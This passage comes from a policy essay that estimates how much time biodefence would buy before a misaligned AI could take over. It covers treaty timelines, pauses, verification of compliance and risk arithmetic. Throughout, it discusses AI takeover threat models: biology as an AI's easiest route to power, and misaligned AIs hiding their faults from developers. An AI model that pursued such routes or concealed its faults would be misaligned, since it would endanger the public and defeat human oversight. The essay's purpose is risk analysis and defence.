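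Negotiating a treaty that restrains many countries can take far longer. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, three years and eight months later. Both of these negotiations succeeded, and a fair sample would include some that produced no treaty.

### What fits into each delay

Suppose companies and governments immediately notice that AI has passed the old capability threshold, and then act about as fast as they did in 2026 or 1963.

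| Delay | What could probably happen | What probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | One company pauses or withholds a model; governments use powers they already have; leaders talk on a channel that already works | An agreement across the industry; any new law |
| Three months | Companies sign a voluntary accord; evaluators start work where a company has already agreed; two governments agree in principle | A law in force; a treaty with inspections |
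| Twelve months | Two governments sign a simple treaty and bring it into force; legislators pass an emergency law | Audits on the Illinois timetable; monitoring equipment in most large data centres |

Each step also leaves less time for the others. In 2026, 71 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the accord. The same delay would leave about 20 days in the middle case. The accord also did not require anyone to slow down. Following the 1963 timetable, including the time before the treaty took effect, would take 347 days, leaving only 18 even in the slow case.

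People might move faster after a worse scare than the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody. But they might spend the first weeks arguing about whether the danger was real, as they did after that attack.

### How a quick slowdown stretches the delay

The delay lasts longer if companies and governments slow AI down while it is still between the old bar and the raised one. Suppose the margin is one year and every leading developer returns to the 2025–26 pace t days after AI passes the old bar. At s times that pace, AI covers s × t days' worth of the margin before they slow down. The total delay, in days, is

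t + (365 − s × t),

provided AI has not already covered the whole margin.

| Days until developers slow down | Delay in the middle case (s = 4) | Delay in the fast case (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| They never do | 91 | 18 |
| 71 | 152 | 18 |
| 29 | 278 | 18 |
| 14 | 323 | 99 |
| 5 | 350 | 270 |

Each day sooner that companies and governments start a slowdown adds three days to the total in the middle case and nineteen in the fast case. In the fast case, a response as quick as OpenAI's second pause would turn 18 days into nine months, while one as slow as its first would gain nothing. These figures are generous because they assume every developer complies and the pace drops immediately.

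### Amodei's year or two

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act for themselves well enough to be worth studying. Current models can, so developers can now learn from studying them.

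An Anthropic co-founder proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Some agreements among competitors would be legally difficult without government support. He favored starting before there is a law because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

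With a one-year margin, hardening alone gives the lower end of his range only in the slow case. In the middle case, developers would also have to slow down within days of AI passing the old threshold.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, adds a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days as the general rule. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety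 and security, with more than a hundred other staff to follow, while smaller research projects continue.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer extremely weak. He had compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop the car. For the sake of argument, he assumed that once AI was improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to become dangerous. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei asked for in September. The true gain would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the older models during each wait.

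OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company favours basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a waiting period, a threshold requires a test that developers trust. Companies would have to choose between these approaches, or combine them, before one rule could bind everyone.

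### A decade under Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, presents as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China make a deal to prevent runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like this happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe is about 15%.

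The plan has four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Companies would publish how they train their models. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other country could verify that it did. By the mid-2030s AI would outperform the best human experts, and the countries would keep it at that level until alignment was solved.

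Kokotajlo wants such a long period because misaligned AIs could hide their faults until it was too late to fix them. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research, but a few years might be enough with trustworthy AI researchers that were as capable as humans and much faster.

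Hardening could protect the start of a ten-year deal on AI, when governments are still negotiating and the AIs they are negotiating about are getting more capable. No plausible amount of masks and filters would delay an AI takeover by the full ten years.

#### Checking that everyone complies

A data centre can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, and an inspector has to tell which it is doing without seeing trade secrets or private conversations. Kokotajlo wants engineers to work on monitoring devices, kits that would limit existing chips to running finished models, and auditing tools that protect privacy. He says about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. He doesn't think a secret project using smuggled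 chips could keep up with the open ones.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. As a rough guess, engineers might need a year to design the devices and let both governments try to fool them, then another year to install them. Those two years would be twice what the slow case allows. If engineers finished the design before AI reached the old bar, they might just have time to install the devices.

The record of nuclear monitoring suggests that two years is optimistic. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories was still incomplete more than 25 years later. The treaty has never come into force, though, so there has been little urgency to finish the network.

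Human inspectors can start sooner, as embedded evaluators did at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns that companies have not given such evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Governments would be even more protective with inspectors from a rival country.

### Rivals who keep racing

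If one company slows down and its rivals don't, most of the gain disappears, because the delay ends when any company's AI passes the raised bar. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead and stops entirely. If the runner-up continues at its current pace, it reaches the raised bar two months after the leader would have, so the pause gains at most two months, however long it lasts. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

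Countries face the same problem with more suspicion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for slower progress with "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Less than two weeks after the essay came out, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue, which does not require either of them to slow down.

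Amodei's own proposal contains some of this tension. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions would help an agreement hold because they make a secret Chinese project harder, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that a slowdown is another way to keep China behind.

A deal that collapses could leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo notes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing, so developers who broke an agreement after some years might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when they signed it, and the race would go much faster. Plan A is therefore designed to be reversible. If the deal breaks down, the countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

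Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could gain some time before anyone signed a treaty. The argument weakens as Chinese companies get closer to the frontier, or if they obtain new American methods and keep advancing.

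### Preparing the steps beforehand

Preparation is the best answer to much of this objection because rivals lose almost nothing by it. A company that agrees today on what would trigger a pause doesn't fall behind before the pause begins, and then its competitors have to pause too. Early work can also save a lot of time. The final test ban talks, held in Moscow in July 1963, took ten days because negotiators had been arguing about a ban since 1958 and each side knew what the other would accept.

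oliviahelens makes a similar case for building the capacity to slow AI research without deciding yet whether to use it. The Institute for Progress, where she works, recommends a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for evaluating AI models, as well as clearer roles for federal agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI and faster work on tools for verifying agreements. She is wary of giving governments more power over technology, and she prefers measures that would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a slowdown. Biodefence is one of them.

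A reader of *AI 2040* objected in the comments that the plan assumes political leaders will think about AI much as safety researchers do by 2028, even though presidents and legislators also have elections, wars and angry voters to consider. The reader thought a government that did take the danger seriously might prefer to seize the AI companies.

Prepared steps are easier to take under that sort of pressure if they take effect by default. Amodei concluded in November that only legislation can ensure that every company complies. If Congress had already written a trigger and a waiting period into law, a president who wanted to keep racing would have to persuade Congress to change the law, and political delays would then favour caution.

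## Deciding what the time is worth

The extra time is worth paying for if it makes an AI takeover less likely, and biodefence may also be worth its cost for other reasons. Multiplying the estimates from the earlier steps shows roughly how much the extra time changes the chance of takeover. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for giving a reliable number.

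### Multiplying the steps together

For a margin of one year,

fall in takeover risk = P × D × T × V.

P is the chance that a biological attack is the AI's easiest route to power, by a wide enough gap for the whole margin to count. D is the share of the defences' full benefit that is in place when AI reaches the old bar. T is how many months the margin lasts. V is how many percentage points each extra month takes off the chance of a takeover.

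The table uses illustrative values of 30% for P, 50% for D and 0.5 points a month for V.

| Case | Months bought | Calculation | Fall in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 12 × 0.5 | 0.9 points |
| Middle | 3 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 | 0.22 points |
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.045 points |

If the chance of a takeover were 20% without the defences, they would reduce it to 19.1% in the slow case and about 19.96% in the fast one. Weighting the slow, middle and fast cases at 50%, 30% and 20% gives an average reduction of 0.53 percentage points, of which 0.45 comes from the slow case.

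The 50% for D means half of the full benefit, which takes much more than half of the equipment because partial coverage protects a population poorly. D also probably differs between the cases. The earlier guesses were a 70% chance of having the defences ready by late 2032, 40% by late 2029 and 10% by late 2027. If the slow case is matched with the latest date and the fast case with the earliest, the three results become 1.26, 0.18 and 0.009 points.

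### Counting research as well as months

A month in the fast case may be worth more than a month in the slow one, because AI would be doing more safety research then. Under Greenblatt and Larsen's rough 0.6 rule, safety research would go 2.3 times as fast as now in the middle case and 6 times as fast in the fast case. V would rise by less than these factors, because some of the value of time comes from decisions by companies and governments, which AI hardly speeds up.

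| What a month is worth | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 points | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.045 |
| Half from research under the 0.6 rule, half from decisions | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| All from research under the 0.6 rule | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| All from research that keeps up with capability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The half-and-half assumption seems the most reasonable of the four. Under it, the fast case is worth three and a half times as much as in the first calculation, but still less than a fifth as much as the slow case. Takeoff speed would stop mattering only if safety research kept up with capability, which is hard to count on because AI agents have done poorly on open-ended research.

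### Which input matters most

The formula is a product, so a 10% change in any input changes the answer by 10%, but people should be more unsure about some inputs than others. The next table starts from the middle case and varies one input at a time across a range that a reasonable person might defend.

| Input | Range | Fall in takeover risk | Largest result ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier | 20 to 1 | 0.045 to 0.9 points | 20 |
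| Value of a month | 0.1 to 1 point | 0.045 to 0.45 | 10 |
| Share of the benefit in place | 10% to 70% | 0.045 to 0.32 | 7 |
| Chance that biology is the easiest route | 10% to 60% | 0.075 to 0.45 | 6 |
| Margin | 0.5 to 2 years | 0.11 to 0.45 | 4 |

The speed of AI progress affects the answer most, but biosecurity spending can't change that speed. A health department can instead change the share of the benefit that is in place, and raising that share from 10% to 70% multiplies the result by seven.

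Armies and terrorists have almost never used biological agents, and nobody has a good explanation why, according to the summary of a workshop held by a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026). The technical barriers seem low. One possible reason is that guns, explosives and chemicals look more likely to work, which would also give an AI reason to prefer another route. Another is that the taboo against biological weapons is stronger than people assume, but a misaligned AI might not share it and couldn't catch the disease. The record therefore supports putting the chance that biology is the easiest route for an AI below 50%, but doesn't settle how far below.

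### What Greenblatt's plans imply about a month

V has the least evidence behind it. The closest thing to a sourced value comes from a set of plans Greenblatt published in October 2025, each assuming less political will than the last.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety during a slow, controlled takeoff |
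| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and spend it on a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Use its lead on safety, then hand over to AI quickly and perhaps messily |
| D | A small team inside a company | No secured lead | Get what research it can from limited computing power and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

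He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The difference is 68 percentage points over ten years, or 0.57 points a month, which is close to the illustrative figure of 0.5.

Kokotajlo's views give a similar figure. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He puts the chance of catastrophe under his own ten-year Plan A at 15%. If the two risks are comparable, the plan lowers the risk by at least 35 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a month. Both men's figures are personal judgements, and the two have worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

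Both figures reflect more than time. A world that follows Greenblatt's Plan A has ten years, governments that check one another's AI projects, and companies that spend heavily on safety. A world in Plan E has none of these, and an extra three months would achieve very little there because hardly anyone would use them. If a developer has 2% of its researchers working on safety, an extra month produces about a tenth of the safety work that it would with 20%. Some of the 68 points are therefore due to effort and political will, and V could be well below 0.57 in the worlds with the highest risk.

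But dividing by 120 months assumes every month is worth the same, and the first few may be worth much more than the last few. Greenblatt also thinks most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which depends heavily on company staff and leaders. In Plan C, the three months that hardening adds in the middle case are comparable to the lead itself, so they could matter a lot to a company that intended to use them.

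(The scenario *AI 2040* uses some of the same letters differently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), its Plan B means sabotaging rival projects to gain time, and its Plan S means shutting AI development down.)

### When a pause is worth most

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of the lives of people alive today. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk that the launch kills everyone. But about 170,000 people die each day of waiting, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them.

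In his simplest model, the best delay in years is

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)).

p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ after a successful one, which he sets at 1 in 1,400. If the bracketed term after "ln" is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays.

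| Safety work cuts the remaining risk each year by | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 30% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Extra time is worth little if safety progress is very slow, or so fast that most of the work is done early. In the same model, a 20% risk that shrinks by about a quarter a year falls by 0.5 points in the first month, so using the illustrative value of V means assuming fairly rapid safety progress.

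Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work progresses at a constant rate. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can't study the system that will matter most. Once it does, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally a long period of little improvement. A pause is therefore worth most after AGI exists but before anyone has deployed it widely, so he favors moving quickly to AGI and then slowing down. In his calculations, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

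If Bostrom is right, a short delay is worth more than a proportional share of a longer one. For example, if half of a year's safety gains came in the first three months, the middle case in the first calculation would be worth 0.45 points instead of 0.22, and the fast case 0.09 instead of 0.045.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks that a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment and that it will probably take more than a year. If people need eighteen extra months, three months achieve little on their own but are extremely valuable to people who already have fifteen. On this view, biodefence is worth most when added to a long pause.

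The burst of progress that Bostrom describes comes from studying one system while development is paused, and hardening does not pause development. In the fast case, AI makes a year's worth of progress during the eighteen-day delay, so the system researchers examined on the first day would be out of date by the last. Developers would have to stop or slow AI development to get the full benefit.

Bostrom's conclusions about how long to pause also depend on whose interests he counts. He leaves those of future generations for later work, and he notes his 2003 result that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction.

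### Slower progress and human attackers

Bostrom warns that AI not far short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous. Dickens develops this into a trade-off in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a reply to people who want to rush to superintelligence so that it can protect humanity from an engineered plague. He thinks nobody today knows enough biology to make a pathogen that kills everyone. But if AI compressed a century of science into ten years, general knowledge might advance enough for somebody to make one by 2036, even if every AI system refused to help with weapons.

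He thinks AI can reliably remove that danger only by controlling all scientific work and, in effect, society. So the biological danger lasts from when AI speeds up biology until AI controls everything. A short period leaves little time to solve alignment, while a long one gives human attackers more chances. He concludes that biological risk from AI is lowest in worlds where the risk of takeover is highest.

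The slow case, in which hardening buys the most time, therefore also gives people the most time to misuse AI's biological capabilities. If each month of slowdown lowered takeover risk by 0.5 percentage points but added a 0.1-point risk of a human-made biological catastrophe as bad as a takeover, the net gain would be 0.4 points a month. If the added risk were 0.6 points, slowing down would increase the total risk.

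This is a stronger objection to slowing AI than to hardening, which does not slow AI. Defences also reduce the misuse that Dickens fears, so they would make a slowdown safer. In the example, defences that halved the 0.1 would raise the net gain from a month of slowdown to 0.45.

Readers raised several objections to the essay. One argued that a state with a modest budget could probably have made such a pathogen decades ago, and that none has because no state wants to end the world. On that view, the danger comes from small groups that do want to, and it already exists. Another pointed out that people can decide not only whether to speed AI up but also whether to steer it towards monitoring and defence, which might gain a lot of time. A third said that defenders had used early access to Claude Mythos to repair software before attackers could exploit it. That worked because software makers can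 send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can protect the air in buildings that way.

### Developers who spend the margin on speed

Safer conditions can encourage people to take more risk. If AI companies and governments believed that biodefence had made takeover harder, they might develop AI faster, which could use up the time gained.

Suppose AI is d years of progress away from the old bar, and hardening raises the bar by M years of progress. If developers speed up by a factor of (d + M) ÷ d, AI reaches the raised bar on the day it would have reached the old one. With d and M both equal to one year, developers would have to double their pace to cancel the whole delay. But if people expect only a 30% chance that biology is the easiest route and expect half the benefit to be in place, the average margin is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 years, and a 15% speed-up would cancel it. The speed-up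 would also shorten the time for research before AI reached the old bar.

Developers do relax restrictions when protection improves. According to oliviahelens, Anthropic at first had its Fable model refuse every question about biology, but has since cut those refusals by about 85% using better classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is dangerous. This may well be sensible, since most of the questions were harmless, but it shows a company using better protection to offer more.

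Still, AI companies seem to set their pace mainly by what competitors are doing and how many chips they can get, and few are likely to consider the national stock of respirators. The greater danger is probably that a government wanting to reject a slowdown could cite its biodefence programme as the reason. The risk of such a reaction is one reason to say these measures are "very likely" to make the future safer however AI develops, rather than certain to, as oliviahelens says.

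### Benefits without a takeover

The calculations so far leave out the value of biodefence against ordinary pandemics and human attackers. That value doesn't depend on any theory about misaligned AI, and it may be enough to justify the cheaper defences.

Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of another pandemic that bad is 2% a year, which implies 24,000 expected deaths a year. If a stock of 40 million reusable respirators prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 240 lives a year. The stock would cost $2 billion every five years, or $400 million a year, which is about $1.7 million per life saved. American agencies commonly treat a regulation as worthwhile if it prevents a death for up to $10 million or more. The respirators would still meet that standard if the pandemic were only a fifth as likely.

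The risk from human attackers is harder to quantify. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill, and that AI could narrow this gap. If an attack does come, the attacker has large advantages. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, cites a RAND study that found five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which favour the attacker. One is how fast a pathogen spreads, which respirators and clean air directly reduce.

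The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) added AI to the commission's list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines, drugs, and methods for tracing an attack to its source. The commission was thinking of human attackers, but nearly all of these would also help against a misaligned AI.

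The effect on takeover risk could justify spending much more, but only for people who accept the inputs. Lowering the risk by 0.045 percentage points, the lowest result in the first table, would save 3.6 million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill all eight billion people, and 0.9 million if it would kill a quarter of them. If the defences cost the world $100 billion, the lower figure works out to about $110,000 per expected life saved. The same arithmetic would support almost any project that lowered takeover risk by a hundredth of a point, so it can't show that biodefence is the best use of the money.

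Biodefence can also make a pause safer. Binder's *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the background risk that something else destroys civilisation while people wait. In Bostrom's summary, people should launch once the percentage by which safety work cuts the AI risk each year is no greater than the yearly background risk. If the rate of safety progress halved every five years, for example, halving the background risk would make it worth waiting five years longer. Biological threats are only part of the background risk, so the real effect of better biodefence would be smaller.

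### Hardening compared with slowing AI

A pause before AI reaches the bar delays every route to takeover, so the calculation doesn't need P or D. If every leading developer stopped for three months, risk would fall by 1.5 points, at 0.5 points a month. The table shows how likely such a pause would have to be to match a one-year margin from hardening.

| Case | Fall in risk from hardening | Fall in risk from a three-month pause | Chance of a pause that would match hardening |
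|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 60% |
| Middle | 0.22 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Fast | 0.045 | 1.5 | 3% |

Counting the extra research that AI does each month would raise both middle columns equally and leave the last one unchanged. In the fast case, a campaign that made a three-month pause 3 percentage points more likely would lower takeover risk as much as a full biodefence programme. In the slow case, a campaign would have to make the pause 60 points more likely, which is unrealistic.

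Pauses have drawbacks that biodefence does not. They postpone whatever good AI would do. About 15 million people die in any three months, and some of them would have lived if AI had brought forward new medicines. Bostrom also lists many ways for a pause to go wrong. It might come too early, so that people see it as pointless and refuse a later one. Work might move to less careful countries or exempt military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, or the pause could become permanent. He worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

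Biodefence is easier to agree on than a slowdown. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown, but the same sceptic could support a respirator stockpile. However, biodefence loses much more than the slowdown plan from being half finished. Greenblatt says the plan would still do much of its good if governments carried it out partially or badly, because strong transparency and verification achieve a lot by themselves.

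Hardening and a slowdown in AI development work best together. In the fast case, hardening alone lowers the risk by 0.045 points. If developers also returned to the 2025–26 pace five days after AI became capable enough to take over an unhardened world, the delay would grow from eighteen days to about nine months, and the risk would fall by 0.67 points, fifteen times as much. Without hardening, that slowdown would come too late to keep AI below the level needed for takeover. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would make a quick slowdown more realistic.

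### What to fund first

In a fast takeoff, only equipment already in storage helps, but in a slow one, people can keep building defences for most of the year that the margin lasts. This suggests funding defences in roughly the following order.

| When to pay | Defence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now, whatever the forecast | Reusable respirators stored near essential workers | They exist, cost little and protect each wearer even if nobody else has one |
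| Now, whatever the forecast | Sequencing for early warning | Respirators help only if people know when to put them on |
| Now, whatever the forecast | Tests of emergency air cleaning | They are cheap and could give an answer within about a year |
| Start the cheap part now and decide on the rest later | Trials of far-UVC; contracts promising to buy drugs that work against many viruses | Delay now pushes back every later step |
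| Only if takeoff looks slow or distant | Fitting permanent air systems in ordinary buildings | It costs the most and takes years |
| Only if takeoff looks slow, or for ordinary pandemics | Vaccine factories kept staffed between emergencies | Even a very quick vaccine takes months |

Laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders belong with the early measures because they cost little, though they would do more against human attackers than against a capable AI. oliviahelens supports one such bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The programme also needs someone to run it, but according to CGSR's workshop summary, the United States has stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function. Restoring that function would cost very little compared with the equipment it would organise.

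Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the view that work on AI risk in general should concentrate on the fast case because it is the most urgent. It accepts that detailed plans using techniques that are ready today are most valuable if AI arrives soon, but warns that people can't always postpone the work that is more useful if AI arrives later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of the same article, adds that money, researchers and knowledge can grow in the meantime. By the figures in the first table, a slow takeoff with a 5% chance would add as much to the expected benefit as a fast one with a 95% chance.

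The early measures help in every case. Once a government has bought respirators and paid for sequencing, it has done most of what it can for the fast case, and it can spend further money on far-UVC trials without neglecting that case.

Several developments should change the plan:

- **Faster progress.** If the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 15 points, now about a year's gain, in six months, and then did so again, governments should stop relying on any project that needs more than a year to finish and move the money into stock.
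- **An easier route.** If AI agents kept breaking into well-defended networks, hacking would probably be the easiest path to power, and computer security would deserve the next dollar. If defenders learned to fix software faster than AI could break it, biology would be more likely to be the easiest route, and biodefence would be worth more.
- **A working brake.** A binding agreement that made developers slow down within days of an agreed trigger would multiply the value of any margin, so it would be a reason to spend more on hardening.
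- **Late deliveries.** If a government has ordered 30 million respirators and received five million, planners should use the five million and lower D to match.
- **Better safety research by AI.** If agents began to produce open-ended alignment research that experts accepted, each month in a fast takeoff would be worth several times more, and defences that buy only weeks would look much better.
- **Stronger help for beginners.** If a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial with current models found that chatbots helped novices a great deal, human attackers would be the nearer danger, and governments would have reason to buy the early measures immediately, whatever they thought about takeover.
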